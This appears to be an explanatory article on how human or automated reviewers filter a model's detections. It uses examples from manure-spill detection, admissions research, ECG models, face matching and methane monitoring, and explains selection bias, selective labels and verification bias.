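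The detections that went to both partners suggest that staff rejected some real cases, as expected if they applied a single bar. But high scores were overrepresented in that sample, so it provides little evidence about how many real cases staff rejected at low scores.

To rule out chance, an agency would need to follow up more of the low-scoring detections that passed the screen. About 40 would usually be enough to tell a true rate of 52% from one of 30%. The reviewers could also record a probability and a reason for each verdict. If they apply a single bar, the low-scoring detections that pass should have stronger reasons recorded than the high-scoring ones. If easy false positives are the explanation, most of the reasons recorded for rejecting low-scoring detections should be obvious objects, such as hedges or buildings.

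An analyst could match the investigation results in Stanford RegLab's public dataset to the scores, then estimate how strongly the score still predicted confirmation among the 123 followed-up detections and how uncertain that estimate is. The analyst couldn't use the dataset to estimate a(s) and b(s), because nobody visited most of the rejected sites.

### Compensatory selection

Compensatory selection lets strength on one kind of evidence make up for weakness on another. Huber, Cohen and Staub (2022) introduced the term in *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* to explain why admissions test scores often seem not to predict which students will do well. Their example is basketball, where height is plainly an advantage. Yet among 540 players in the 2018 NBA season, height didn't correlate with points scored or with a statistic that measures a player's overall contribution.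 A very tall player may get into the league mostly because of his height, but a short one has to be exceptional at nearly everything else. Short players in the league therefore tend to be better at the rest of the game, which offsets their disadvantage in height.

This effect is called Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. When items are selected on a combination of two unrelated traits, those traits become negatively related among the selected items. Suppose there are 100 detections, half with high scores and half with low ones. In each half, 25 have strong supporting evidence, such as a plausible shape on a suitable field, and 25 don't. A detection is real 10% of the time if it has neither a high score nor strong support, 50% of the time if it has one of them, and 90% of the time if it has both. Before screening, 70% of high-scoring detections and 30% of low-scoring ones are real. A reviewer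 then rejects only the 25 detections that have neither a high score nor strong support. All the remaining low-scoring detections have strong support, but only half of the high-scoring ones do. The low-scoring group is now 50% real and the high-scoring group is still 70% real, so the gap between them has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 20.

Huber and colleagues tested the idea on ten million simulated applicants. Each had four hidden traits, and the chance of finishing a degree depended on having enough of all four. An admissions committee saw noisy measures of the traits (a test score, grades, reference letters and a personal statement), added them up and accepted the top 10%. When the test was invalid, meaning it measured nothing relevant, 33.4% of applicants finished their degrees if the committee accepted everyone.

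| The simulated test | Correlation with completion among accepted students | Completion when the committee uses the test | Completion when it ignores the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid | Strongly negative | 52.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, with the right weight | Positive but weaker than among applicants | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, with 30% too much weight | Close to zero | 60.0% | 55.1% |
| Valid, and grades partly measure the same trait | Zero | 62.8% | 60.8% |

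In the last two rows, a researcher who looked only at accepted students would conclude that the test was worthless, although the completion rate would fall if the committee ignored it. The invalid test produced a negative correlation, even when the committee rejected only 5% of applicants, because students who got in on a meaningless high score were weaker in other respects. Huber and colleagues therefore argue that a lack of correlation between test scores and success among accepted students is evidence that the test predicts success among applicants.

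The argument holds only if the committee gave the test some weight. If a committee applies a strict cut-off and then never sees the scores, an invalid test also shows no correlation among accepted students. Likewise, a flat relationship between score and accuracy after screening suggests an informative score only if the reviewer used the score or the image features it reflects. Huber and colleagues also warn that pooling degree programmes can hide the effect, since selective programmes may have both higher-scoring students and more money to support them. Pooling regions or reviewers could distort a screening trial in a similar way.

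How well a piece of evidence predicts outcomes after selection depends heavily on how much weight the selector gave it. Small (2017), in *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, simulated admissions based on a test score and research experience, which were equally important to performance. When the committee gave the test twice as much weight as experience, the test no longer had a significant correlation with performance among admitted students, and in the less qualified half of them the correlation was negative. Small adds that a strong correlation among admitted students may mean that the committee gave a variable too little weight. By the same logic, if high-scoring detections on a screened list are much more reliable than low-scoring ones, the reviewer probably should have been stricter with the low scores or more lenient with the high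 ones. In the bell-curve calculation, high-scoring detections were still slightly more reliable than low-scoring ones after a reviewer weighed everything correctly, so if the score doesn't predict accuracy at all, the reviewer may have given it slightly too much weight.

### Dawes and the missing comparison group

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the basic argument in a 1975 *Science* article, *Graduate Admission Variables and Future Success*. Its central claim, quoted in the 2017 blog post *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*, is that variables used to admit students must have low correlations with those students' later success. This is because few applicants get in with both poor grades and poor test scores, so at many universities the two are negatively related among admitted students.

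Dawes saw no practical way to measure a variable's true value without admitting some applicants regardless of it, preferably at random. Following the careers of rejected applicants wouldn't help, because rejection changes what happens to them. Rejected detections are easier to study because an office reviewer's decision doesn't change whether a field has manure on it. A volunteer who visits a rejected site promptly can find out what the reviewer missed.

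Selection also makes the selector look less accurate. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compared an admissions committee's ratings of psychology students with the ratings that faculty gave them later. The correlation was 0.19, compared with 0.38 for a formula based on test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Dawes uses the comparison to argue for formulas over expert judgement. But only 23 students had comparable committee ratings, and all of them had got in partly because of those ratings, which would have lowered the correlation. If WDNR's staff had rated their confidence in each detection, the ratings would probably have predicted accuracy less well among the detections they passed than among all 533.

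### The difference from restricted range

A more familiar problem, restricted range, can also make a good predictor look poor. If a college takes only applicants with the top 5% of test scores, its students' scores differ so little that the differences are mostly noise and can't correlate strongly with anything. Statisticians can correct for this by comparing the spread of scores among students with the spread among applicants. Huber and colleagues know of no such correction for compensatory selection. Compensatory selection can occur even when the selected group's scores vary widely. Accepted students covered nearly 80% of the range of test scores in the simulation that produced a zero correlation, and NBA players ranged in height from 5 feet 9 inches to 7 feet 3 inches.

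(Small uses "range restriction" for both effects, so the terms don't always match between papers.)

In the formula for the odds at each score, a/b equals 1 if a selector looks only at the score, because real and false detections with the same score then have the same chance of passing. Such selection narrows the range of scores, which lowers the correlation between score and accuracy, but it doesn't change the share of real detections at any given score, whereas compensatory selection does change it. In Wisconsin, the researchers restricted the range by sending WDNR only detections scored above 0.5. That restriction applied both before and after the staff's screening, so it can't explain why the share of real detections changed at particular scores.

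### When the relationship reverses

If a/b rises fast enough as the score falls, selection can reverse a predictor's relationship with the outcome. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) describes this problem in models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The models looked for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. To establish the diagnosis, doctors have to thread a catheter into the heart's arteries. They do this only for patients they already suspect have the condition, so their decisions to test act as the filter.

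Some forms of the syndrome show clearly on an ECG, while others, such as unstable angina, may not show at all. A doctor who tests a patient with a normal ECG usually has another reason to do so, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Tested patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have a form of the disease that an ECG doesn't show. A model trained only on tested patients can learn to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

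A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of patients have the hidden form of the disease, whatever their ECG result. Among patients with normal ECGs, doctors test 60% of those who have the hidden form and 5% of those who don't. Among patients with abnormal ECGs, they test 95% and 80%. The ratios of these testing rates are 12 for normal ECGs and about 1.2 for abnormal ones, so 57% of tested patients with normal ECGs have the hidden form, compared with 12% of those with abnormal ECGs. The visible form affects 5% of all patients with normal ECGs and 35% of those with abnormal ones. If it is equally common among tested patients with the same ECG result, and no patient has both forms, 62% of tested patients with normal ECGs have the disease, compared with 47% of those with abnormal ECGs.

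The untested patients follow a companion formula:

odds(real | s, rejected) = odds(real | s) × (1 − a(s)) / (1 − b(s))

In the example, about 10% of untested patients with normal ECGs are ill, compared with 38% of those with abnormal ECGs. A model that had learned the risks of tested patients perfectly would wrongly rank untested patients with normal ECGs as more likely to be ill than those with abnormal ECGs.

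Schubert and colleagues trained three ECG models on 2,437 emergency visits in which the patient had a catheter test within ten days. Among tested patients, the models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass surgery with AUROCs of 0.740 to 0.770. (AUROC is the AUC defined earlier, so 0.5 is chance level.) The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits without a catheter or stress test. Nobody had established whether these patients had the syndrome, so the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days instead. The AUROCs fell to between 0.381 and 0.478, so patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

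The comparison is imperfect because both the patients and the outcome changed. Some people may also have gone untested because they were too frail for an invasive procedure, and frail patients have more cardiac events for other reasons. The researchers excluded patients with certain existing conditions, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

They also trained separate models for different forms of the disease, using data from a hospital in Chongqing where every patient had the catheter test. When they applied these models to the untested emergency patients, the ones trained on heart attacks had AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.709, so the ECGs contained useful information about those patients. The model trained on unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.310. In the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event, compared with 5.7% in the tenth it scored highest. A model trained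 on all forms together, with unstable angina making up about 70% of the cases, was close to chance at 0.517. Patients with its highest and lowest scores had more events than those in the middle.

The unstable angina result may have a simpler explanation. The Chongqing patients without unstable angina included people having heart attacks, so the model may have learned to give low scores to ECGs that showed signs of a heart attack. Consistent with this, its AUROC for major cardiac events among tested emergency patients was 0.402, also below 0.5. The three models trained on stents and surgery don't have this flaw, so they are better evidence for the proposed mechanism.

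Schubert and colleagues isolated that mechanism in a simulation. They made 70% of the disease invisible to the model and varied how strongly testing depended on other clinical signs. When testing was random, the model was better than chance on untested patients. As testing became more selective, its AUROC fell below 0.5, eventually reaching 0.38. This reversal occurred only when hidden disease and selective testing were both present.

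### Learning from screened cases

Data have selective labels when a person's decision determines which outcomes are observed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such data estimates the chance that a case is real given that an expert has already passed it. This is the right estimate for ranking the cases that passed, but not for deciding which cases to screen.

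If the Wisconsin researchers had recalibrated their model on the 123 detections that specialists followed up, the new scores would all be close to 0.52. These scores would be accurate for detections that had passed the same staff's screen, and specialists could correctly conclude from them that there was no point in visiting high-scoring sites first. But if another state used the new scores without screening, it would expect about 52 real cases among 100 detections that the original model had scored at 0.55, and would find about eight.

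The original score can still be useful for rejected detections. In the bell-curve calculation with a bar at 50%, about 7% of the rejected low-scoring detections are real, compared with 18% of the rejected high-scoring ones. An agency with time to recheck some rejections would do better to start with the high-scoring ones, even though the score barely predicts accuracy among the detections that passed.

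A common remedy for selective labels is to give more weight to checked cases that resemble the unchecked ones. This requires every kind of case to have some chance of being checked, but De-Arteaga and colleagues note that experts often reject certain kinds every time. It also requires the analyst to know what drove the selection. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, weights based only on the ECG left the AUROC unchanged at 0.378. Weights that also used the clinical signs behind the doctors' decisions raised it to 0.638. For Wisconsin, weights based on the winter image alone would probably fail in the same way, because staff also looked at summer images.

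Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, show that an analyst can estimate how accurate and how fair any possible algorithm would be under the standard assumption that the recorded features capture everything relevant to both selection and outcome. Without that assumption, the data generally allow only a range of estimates. They are concerned partly for legal reasons, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and a figure based only on observed outcomes may overstate accuracy.

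De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a different remedy, which treats an expert's rejection as the correct answer for cases that experts almost always reject. They tested it on 83,311 referrals to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The outcome, whether a child was later removed from home, was known only for referrals that call workers chose to investigate. With the real data, the remedy made little difference, because a model trained on investigated cases already gave low risk scores to the referrals that workers confidently rejected. In a partly artificial version of the data, where the researchers assumed that confident rejections were correct, the model without the remedy rated many of those referrals as risky, and the remedy fixed this.

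Rothbacher and colleagues made a broader version of the same assumption by counting every rejected detection as false. The assumption is most reliable for hedges and buildings that any reviewer would reject, and least reliable for faint patches on which reviewers might disagree. Training a new model with those patches labelled as false would lead it to repeat the staff's mistakes.

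## What the reviewer knows that the model does not

A reviewer improves a list of detections only by telling apart real and false ones that the model scored alike. The reviewer may be able to do this because they have other data, such as an image from another season (the summer images in Wisconsin, for example), a reading from another sensor or a record of past events at the same site. A specialist may also have background knowledge, such as what kind of manure a farm produces. A person may see more than the model does in the same image. In some jobs, the reviewer can test the detection directly, by driving to the field or running the program to see whether it crashes.

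### More information or better use of it

Other data, direct tests and most background knowledge give the reviewer information that the model's input doesn't contain. A reviewer who perceives more than the model does can also get more information from the same input.

Suppose a model detects 100 dark patches that look identical in a winter image, and only 20 of the detections are real. No reviewer or model can separate the real ones from the false ones better than chance using that image alone. A reviewer then opens a July image and finds that the dark patch is still there in 60 of the 80 false detections. Rejecting those 60 leaves 20 real detections and 20 false ones, which raises precision from 20% to 50%.

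Now suppose the winter images do differ, and the reviewer notices that some of the patches have the straight edges of a hedge. The reviewer can reject those too, but so could a model trained on more hedges, so this advantage may disappear with the next version. It is also hard to predict. An agency can read the model's documentation to find out whether it receives July images, but it has to run a test to learn whether its staff see more than the model does in a February image. Extra information is therefore the safer reason to expect a gain from review.

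A reviewer can have information the model lacks and still be less accurate than the model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of two quantities plus some noise. The model is given only the first quantity but uses it perfectly. The expert sees both but notices only whether each is positive or negative, and is also inconsistent. The expert's forecasts can be much worse than the model's and still contain information about the second quantity, which the model can't get from the first.

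Background knowledge is a less secure advantage, because engineers can sometimes build it into the model. PNNL's *Want Better AI?* (2023), a news release from a US national laboratory, describes an algorithm that sorted 124 power-grid events into generator faults and less important disturbances, with about 85% accuracy. An expert studied which kinds of events it got wrong, then scored their own confidence in its later decisions. These scores predicted the algorithm's behaviour better than its own confidence scores did, and in some analyses were twice as accurate. But the algorithm made only about 19 errors, and a statistician with a list of past errors might have found the same pattern without the expert.

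Designers sometimes withhold information from a model to make it faster or easier to train. In *Semi-automatic detection of honeybee brood hygiene*, Batz, Ruttor and colleagues (2022) wanted to find the moments when worker bees open wax-capped cells that contain parasites. Their algorithm reduces the video to 16 statistics, mostly about how bees move their heads and bodies near a cell. A person who checks a flagged moment watches the video itself and can read the number on the bee's back. Combining the two took 70% less time than fully manual analysis.

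### Face matching

In face matching, the reviewer often has little to rely on except perception. The software searches for the faces most similar to a given photograph, so its false matches are people who look like the target, and these are the hardest for a human reviewer to reject.

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on a task modelled on an Australian passport fraud check. For each applicant, commercial software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. On half the trials, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

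The 24 passport staff who review such lists as part of their job were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6% of the time. Answering "not there" on every trial would have scored 50%, though it would never catch a fraud. Seven specialist examiners, who have more training and spend much of their day comparing faces, scored 69.1%. They wrongly said that the applicant was missing about as often as the others did but chose the wrong person less often, so their skill mostly removed false positives. Length of service didn't predict accuracy, which ranged from 20% to 85% among the passport staff.

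In an older experiment with lists of ten faces, people made errors on only about 30% of trials. The photos in that study were taken on the same day, while the Australian ones were years apart, but ageing can't explain why people also did badly when the applicant wasn't in the list. White and colleagues think the Australian task was harder because software searching a huge database finds closer look-alikes than a researcher choosing from a small set. A comparison they hadn't planned offers only a hint of this: people did slightly worse on white applicants, who make up about three-quarters of Australian passport holders and so have more potential look-alikes in the database.

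The experiment measured only perception. At work, checking the list is one of several checks on an application, and the others may provide evidence that a photograph doesn't. Perception alone is weak even when no software has chosen the faces. In White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, officers compared photos with people standing in front of them, accepted 14% of the fraudulent photos, and did no better than students.

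Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, measured how the difficulty of spotting false matches changes with the software's score. They took false matches from four commercial algorithms and sorted them by the strictest threshold each would pass. Without seeing the software's verdict, 801 untrained volunteers judged whether pairs of photos showed the same person. They correctly accepted 67% of the true matches.

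| Share of different-person pairs that the software would accept at thresholds in this band | False matches that volunteers passed | Volunteers' likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 7.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | About 10% | About 6.4 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 3.2 |

This is direct evidence for one explanation of the Wisconsin results, that false positives with low scores are easier to spot. Unlike in Wisconsin, the researchers knew the truth about every item, and the pass rate for false matches more than doubled from the lowest band to the highest. The experiment can't show whether the pass rate for true matches also depends on the score, because all the true matches scored above the highest band.

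In the highest band, the volunteers' likelihood ratio also varied by algorithm, from about 2.4 for one algorithm's matches to about 4.1 for another's, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. An agency that compares algorithms only by their own error rates could choose one whose mistakes its staff are unlikely to catch.

Raising the threshold from the bottom of the highest band to the top would remove 90% of the false matches and, for all four algorithms, lose at most 1% of the true ones. The volunteers removed 79% of the false matches and lost a third of the true ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the volunteers, because Edakoth and colleagues chose false matches near the top of each band and true matches with unusually low scores. The photos were also high quality, which probably helped the software. Even so, untrained review would be a poor substitute for a stricter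 threshold on photos like these.

People can make face-matching software more accurate even when both see the same photos. In *Unlocking the power of partnership*, Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025) averaged the software's scores with the ratings that each of 73 people, including students and forensic examiners, gave to 84 pairs of photos. The software alone had an AUC of 0.947, and the mean AUC of the combinations was 0.962. People helped even when their own AUC was up to about 0.09 below the software's, presumably because they made different mistakes. But about a quarter of the combinations did worse than the software alone.

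In a second test with 184 people and 20 harder pairs, combining one person's judgement with the software's gave an average AUC of 0.944, below the software's 0.958. Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the two only if the person and the software are similarly accurate, and otherwise using the software alone. This raised the average AUC in both tests. But they chose the accuracy cut-off using the same data they used to measure the improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller with new people. The software in the first test was also a network from 2015, and as software improves, fewer people will be accurate enough to help.

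Results are similar when people see the software's answer before they decide. In Carragher, Sturman and Hancock's *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), the average participant helped by simulated face-matching software did worse than the software alone, while a more skilled subgroup did better. Part of the problem is how people use advice, which a later section covers.

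Two equally accurate experts may not filter equally well. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* compares forensic examiners with "super-recognisers", people with exceptional natural ability. Both groups were highly accurate, but super-recognisers decided quickly and confidently and leaned toward saying that two photos showed the same person. Examiners worked slowly and had no such leaning. An agency that mainly wants to remove false matches would probably do better with the examiners.

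### Methane alerts

Analysts who look for methane leaks in satellite data have much more information than the detection model. *Operational machine learning for remote spectroscopic detection of CH4 point sources* (Růžička, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2025) describes the model behind the United Nations' Methane Alert and Response System (MARS), which notifies governments and companies of large leaks. The satellites record light at many wavelengths, and a standard calculation called a matched filter reduces these measurements to a single map of apparent methane. The model looks for plumes in that map and in an ordinary colour image. Roads, solar panels and desert dunes can look like methane on the map.

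The analysts see the same two images as the model, but they also have the wind direction, maps of oil and gas sites and other infrastructure, and a high-resolution picture of the ground. For faint plumes, the most useful evidence is images of the same place from other dates and satellites. A dune that resembles methane should do so on every pass, while a real plume changes with the wind and disappears when someone fixes the leak.

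In its first 11 months, the model correctly detected 2,851 plumes and produced 28,738 false positives in the scenes that analysts inspected. Its precision was therefore about 9%. The true figure may be lower, because analysts could confirm a plume without checking the other detections in the same scene. They also found 1,076 plumes the model had missed.

These numbers measure how much the analysts removed, but not the analysts' likelihood ratio, because the analysts' own verdicts served as the truth. At least two analysts had checked every plume in the data used to train the model, and MARS requires a third to confirm a plume before it notifies anyone. Some companies later confirmed leaks independently. In Libya, an operator relit a flare that the wind had blown out, and in Oman, repair crews fixed a faulty valve and a leaking pipe within 48 hours of a notification. But the detections that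 analysts rejected have no such checks.

Růžička and colleagues tried giving the model some of the analysts' extra information. Adding the wind to its input barely changed its overall score. On 200 full satellite scenes, the average number of false positives rose from about 3,600 to about 5,600, although that number varied a lot between training runs. Adding the location as well reduced false positives to about 2,400, but the model also found fewer plumes. The researchers left location out of the deployed version because the model might just learn where earlier leaks had been.

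Wind data should be useful, since a plume ought to stretch downwind from its source, but the experiment shows that a model can have this information without using it well. An analyst can combine the wind with a picture of a compressor station and last month's image, whereas the model had only the wind values and one image to learn from. The analyst's advantage here comes from both having more information and being better at using it.

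The background knowledge that helps reviewers reject false positives can also make them miss leaks in unexpected places. *Fully Automatic Trace Gas Plume Detection* (Růžička, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar review process at NASA, where analysts are likely to reject an apparent plume in a wilderness with no visible infrastructure. This is usually sensible, but pipelines sometimes leak in such places, and a new well may be missing from the analysts' map.

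### Direct tests

A direct test can give a reviewer a very high likelihood ratio without any special skill at judging the original evidence. For example, when an AI system reports a software flaw, the program's maintainers can check the report by running the program on the input that supposedly makes it fail, even if they are no better than the AI system at reading code.

Suppose maintainers receive 1,000 reports, of which 50 describe real flaws. They reproduce 40 of the real ones and mistakenly accept 19 of the 950 false ones. Their likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40, which raises precision from 5% to 68%. A reviewer who only reads the reports and has a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise it to about 14%.

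The errors in this example come from limits of the test. Some real flaws appear only with certain hardware or timing, so an attempt to reproduce them may fail. Some false reports do make a program crash, but only through uses that its documentation rules out. The AI system may also supply its own test with the report, and that test may repeat the report's mistake about the program and so seem to confirm the flaw. Maintainers get more independent evidence by testing the unmodified program themselves.

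A direct test also has to measure the same thing the model detected. A flaw stays in a given version of a program until someone changes the code, but a methane leak can stop at any time. NASA's system detected a very large leak in an image from 21 February 2026. An image of the site from another satellite, Tanager-1, showed no plume on 27 February. Růžička and colleagues conclude that the leak had stopped, and they may well be right, but the second image would also have shown no plume if the detection had been false. The volunteer in Wisconsin who found only fresh snow on a field had the same problem.

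### A statistical test for added expertise

Alur and colleagues developed a statistical test for whether a reviewer has useful information that the model lacks. The test starts from the assumption that, among cases with the same model inputs, the reviewer's verdict is unrelated to the truth. If so, the pass rates a and b from the previous section are equal for every possible input.

The test works as follows:

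1. Find pairs of cases with identical inputs, or nearly identical ones.
2. Count the expert's errors on all the pairs.
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two verdicts, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. If the real verdicts have fewer errors than almost all of the shuffled ones, the expert probably used something outside the inputs.

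When verdicts and outcomes are both yes or no, a pair of cases matters only if the expert gave them different verdicts and they had different outcomes. An expert who adds nothing is equally likely to have got such a pair right or wrong.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, and their decisions could be compared with a standard risk score based on nine measurements. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days or came back within 30 days of being sent home.

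By this standard, the doctors were right 55% of the time. They admitted 86% of patients, including 99% of those who needed admission. A simple rule that admitted everyone with a risk score above 1 was right 60% of the time. It admitted 80% of patients, including 98% of those who needed admission. From these figures, a hospital might conclude that the doctors' judgement was worthless.

The researchers looked at 1,000 pairs of patients whose nine measurements were identical. In 44 of these pairs, the doctors admitted only one patient and only one needed admission. The doctors chose the right patient in 42 of the 44, which would almost never happen by chance, so they must have used something that wasn't in the nine measurements. One possibility is whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score leaves out. No algorithm that uses only those nine measurements could fully replace the doctors'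 judgement.

Admission can itself affect the outcome, which weakens the result. An admitted patient may be more likely to receive treatment, which then makes the admission look correct. Counting patients who returned within 30 days reduces this problem. It also helps that a different specialist usually decides on treatment. The test also shows only that the expert adds something, not how much or how to use it.

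For a reviewer of detections, the result depends on what counts as the model's input. If the analyst pairs detections with the same confidence score, a reviewer can pass the test by having other data or by seeing more in the same image, so the test shows whether the reviewer adds anything to this particular model. If the analyst pairs detections with identical images, a reviewer can pass only by using information from outside the image. But identical satellite images hardly ever occur, and Alur and colleagues note that their method doesn't work well when inputs have many dimensions.

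Two later papers offer a way around this. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group inputs that no algorithm in a chosen class can tell apart, even if the inputs aren't identical. If an expert's verdicts still predict the truth within such a group, the expert adds something that no algorithm in that class could. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) extends this into a method that uses the expert's opinion only where it improves on the algorithms, even though the expert may be less accurate on average. This version of the test doesn't distinguish between extra information and better perception, since an algorithm outside the chosen class might detect what the expert sees.

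An agency wouldn't need many pairs to identify a good reviewer. In pairs where one detection is real and the other is false, and the reviewer passes only one of them, the ratio of right choices to wrong ones should be

a(1 − b) / b(1 − a)

where a and b are again the pass rates for real and false detections. For the reviewer in the first section, who passes 90% of real detections and 15% of false ones, this ratio is 51. If 20% of detections are real, 100 pairs would yield about 25 that count, and the reviewer would probably get nearly all of them right. A reviewer as weak as the Wisconsin overlap suggests, with pass rates of 44% and 26%, would get about 16 right and 7 wrong from 100 pairs on a list that is 40% real. That is barely enough to rule out chance.

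The test also requires the agency to know which rejected detections were real. In Wisconsin, it could know this only for the overlap between the two partners' lists. There, the detections that WDNR followed up were real more often than the others that volunteers checked. But even without matching the scores, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five if the screening added nothing. The overlap is therefore too small to show that the staff added anything, though the larger comparisons in the trial suggest that they did.

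### A second model as the reviewer

A second model can also act as a filter. Like a human reviewer, it can bring new information or make better use of the information the first model already had. The methane projects include examples of both.

At MARS, Růžička and colleagues trained the same kind of model several times from different random starting points and averaged the results. Each model received the same images. In 200 full scenes containing 311 plumes, a single model found, on average, 213 plumes and produced 3,565 false positives. Averaging more models reduced the false positives, but only up to a point.

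| Models averaged | Plumes found | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 3,565 |
| 2 | 221 | 3,090 |
| 3 | 217 | 2,284 |
| 5 | 211 | 1,740 |
| 8 | 217 | 1,804 |

Averaging the models' predictions removes errors that arise by chance in training, which differ from one model to the next, but it can't remove false positives that all the models share. Adding more than five models brought no further improvement, and false positives still outnumbered real plumes by about eight to one.

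NASA's system adds a check that uses different evidence. After the models outline each suspected plume, a program compares the light inside the outline with the light from similar ground outside it, wavelength by wavelength, and measures how closely the difference matches methane's known absorption pattern. The satellite recorded this detail, but the matched filter reduced it to one number per pixel before it reached the models. A check can therefore add information by using data from the same satellite that the first model didn't receive.

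Růžička and colleagues compared the two ways of ranking detections on 3,175 scenes. The first 1,000 detections that an analyst would inspect contained 71% more plumes when ranked by the spectral check than when ranked by the models' confidence. From January to March 2026, the system sent analysts only detections that passed a strict spectral threshold. Analysts judged 43 of these 46 detections to be real and one to be wrong, and left two undecided.

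Precision was lower when the researchers ran the system on two years of older images. Of 646 detections that passed the same threshold, analysts accepted 523 (either earlier or after this run), rejected 62 and left 61 undecided. Precision was therefore 81% if the undecided detections count as false. The strict threshold also misses many smaller plumes. NASA tolerates these misses because it wants alerts that people can trust.

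The 523 included 157 plumes that human reviewers had missed. Růžička and colleagues estimate that people had overlooked at least a quarter of the large plumes. Some were in cloudy parts of South East Asia, where the methane maps are noisy, and others were near Australian mines, where analysts are used to seeing false positives. In these places, the spectral check had an advantage over both the reviewers and the first model. But people from the same programme decided which of the 157 were real, so the count isn't fully independent.

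The two automatic steps aren't fully independent either. Both rely on the same satellite and on methane's absorption pattern, so a mineral with a very similar pattern could cause false detections in both. New evidence also helps only if it is clear enough. When the researchers adapted the system to other gases, the spectral check worked better than the models' confidence for carbon monoxide. For ammonia, whose absorption pattern is less distinctive, the models' confidence alone gave the best ranking. For nitrogen dioxide, neither separated real plumes from false ones well.

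The same reasoning applies to a language model that screens another system's alerts. If it reads only the text of an alert, it has no evidence beyond what the first system supplied, so it can improve the list only by reasoning better. If it can look up the original records or run the program in question, it can also catch errors that the text doesn't reveal. A more capable model can still help without new evidence, which may be what happened when Song had an outside model review another model's work. In that case, the operator should also consider using the more capable model for the original search.

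## What the filter throws away and how to measure it

Every real case that a reviewer rejects lowers recall, and the loss is easy to overlook because organisations usually definitively check only the detections that pass. When a specialist visits a field and finds no manure, the agency learns about a false positive, but nobody visits the fields that the office ruled out, so the agency doesn't learn which of those were real cases.

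Checking the accepted detections more thoroughly doesn't help estimate recall. *Automated detection of gibbon calls from passive acoustic monitoring data* (2024) describes a search for gibbons using networks of sound recorders in Malaysia and Cambodia. The researchers checked all 4,965 detections above a threshold of 0.9 and found that about 90% were real, but they couldn't estimate recall across the networks.

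*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that this limit is unavoidable. By the same argument, the specialists' 123 investigations in Wisconsin would have had the same results whether the 410 detections WDNR didn't follow up were all false or all real. Without further assumptions, those investigations can't show that the agency missed fewer than 410 events.

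### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when they measure the accuracy of a test. The definitive check may be a biopsy or another invasive procedure, which doctors mostly order for patients who already have a positive result. Partial verification bias arises when researchers know the truth for only some cases, and an earlier result or judgement influenced which ones. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of PET scans for cancer that has spread from the oesophagus. A doctor can biopsy a bright spot on the scan, but if the scan shows nothing, there is no obvious place to biopsy. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

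Rothbacher and colleagues assumed that all 410 rejected detections were false. The table compares that assumption with a hypothetical case in which 41 of them (10%) were real.

| | Real, as assumed | False, as assumed | Real, if 10% of rejections were wrong | False, if 10% of rejections were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 64 | 59 | 64 | 59 |
| Rejected | 0 | 410 | 41 | 369 |
| Total | 64 | 469 | 105 | 428 |

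In the hypothetical case, the staff keep only 61% of the real cases, not all of them. Their likelihood ratio then falls from about 8 to 4.4, and the model's precision rises from 12% to about 20%. Treating rejected detections as false therefore makes reviewers look better than they are and the model look worse.

Leaving the rejected detections out of the analysis causes a different error. The table would then contain only the 123 detections that passed, so the staff would seem to have accepted every real detection and every false one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes the medical equivalent. If only patients who test positive get the definitive check, the test seems to catch more of the sick patients than it does and to clear fewer of the healthy ones.

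### The Begg–Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. It calculates the share of real cases among checked items with a given result, then applies that share to the unchecked items with the same result. If an agency checked 60 of the 410 rejected detections and found manure at six, or 10%, the correction would estimate 41 real cases among all 410, as in the right half of the table. The agency can't make this estimate without checking some of the rejected detections.

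The correction assumes that, among items with the same result, whether an item was checked is unrelated to whether it was real. The volunteers' visits to fields that WDNR hadn't followed up don't meet this assumption, because the volunteers received mostly high-scoring detections.

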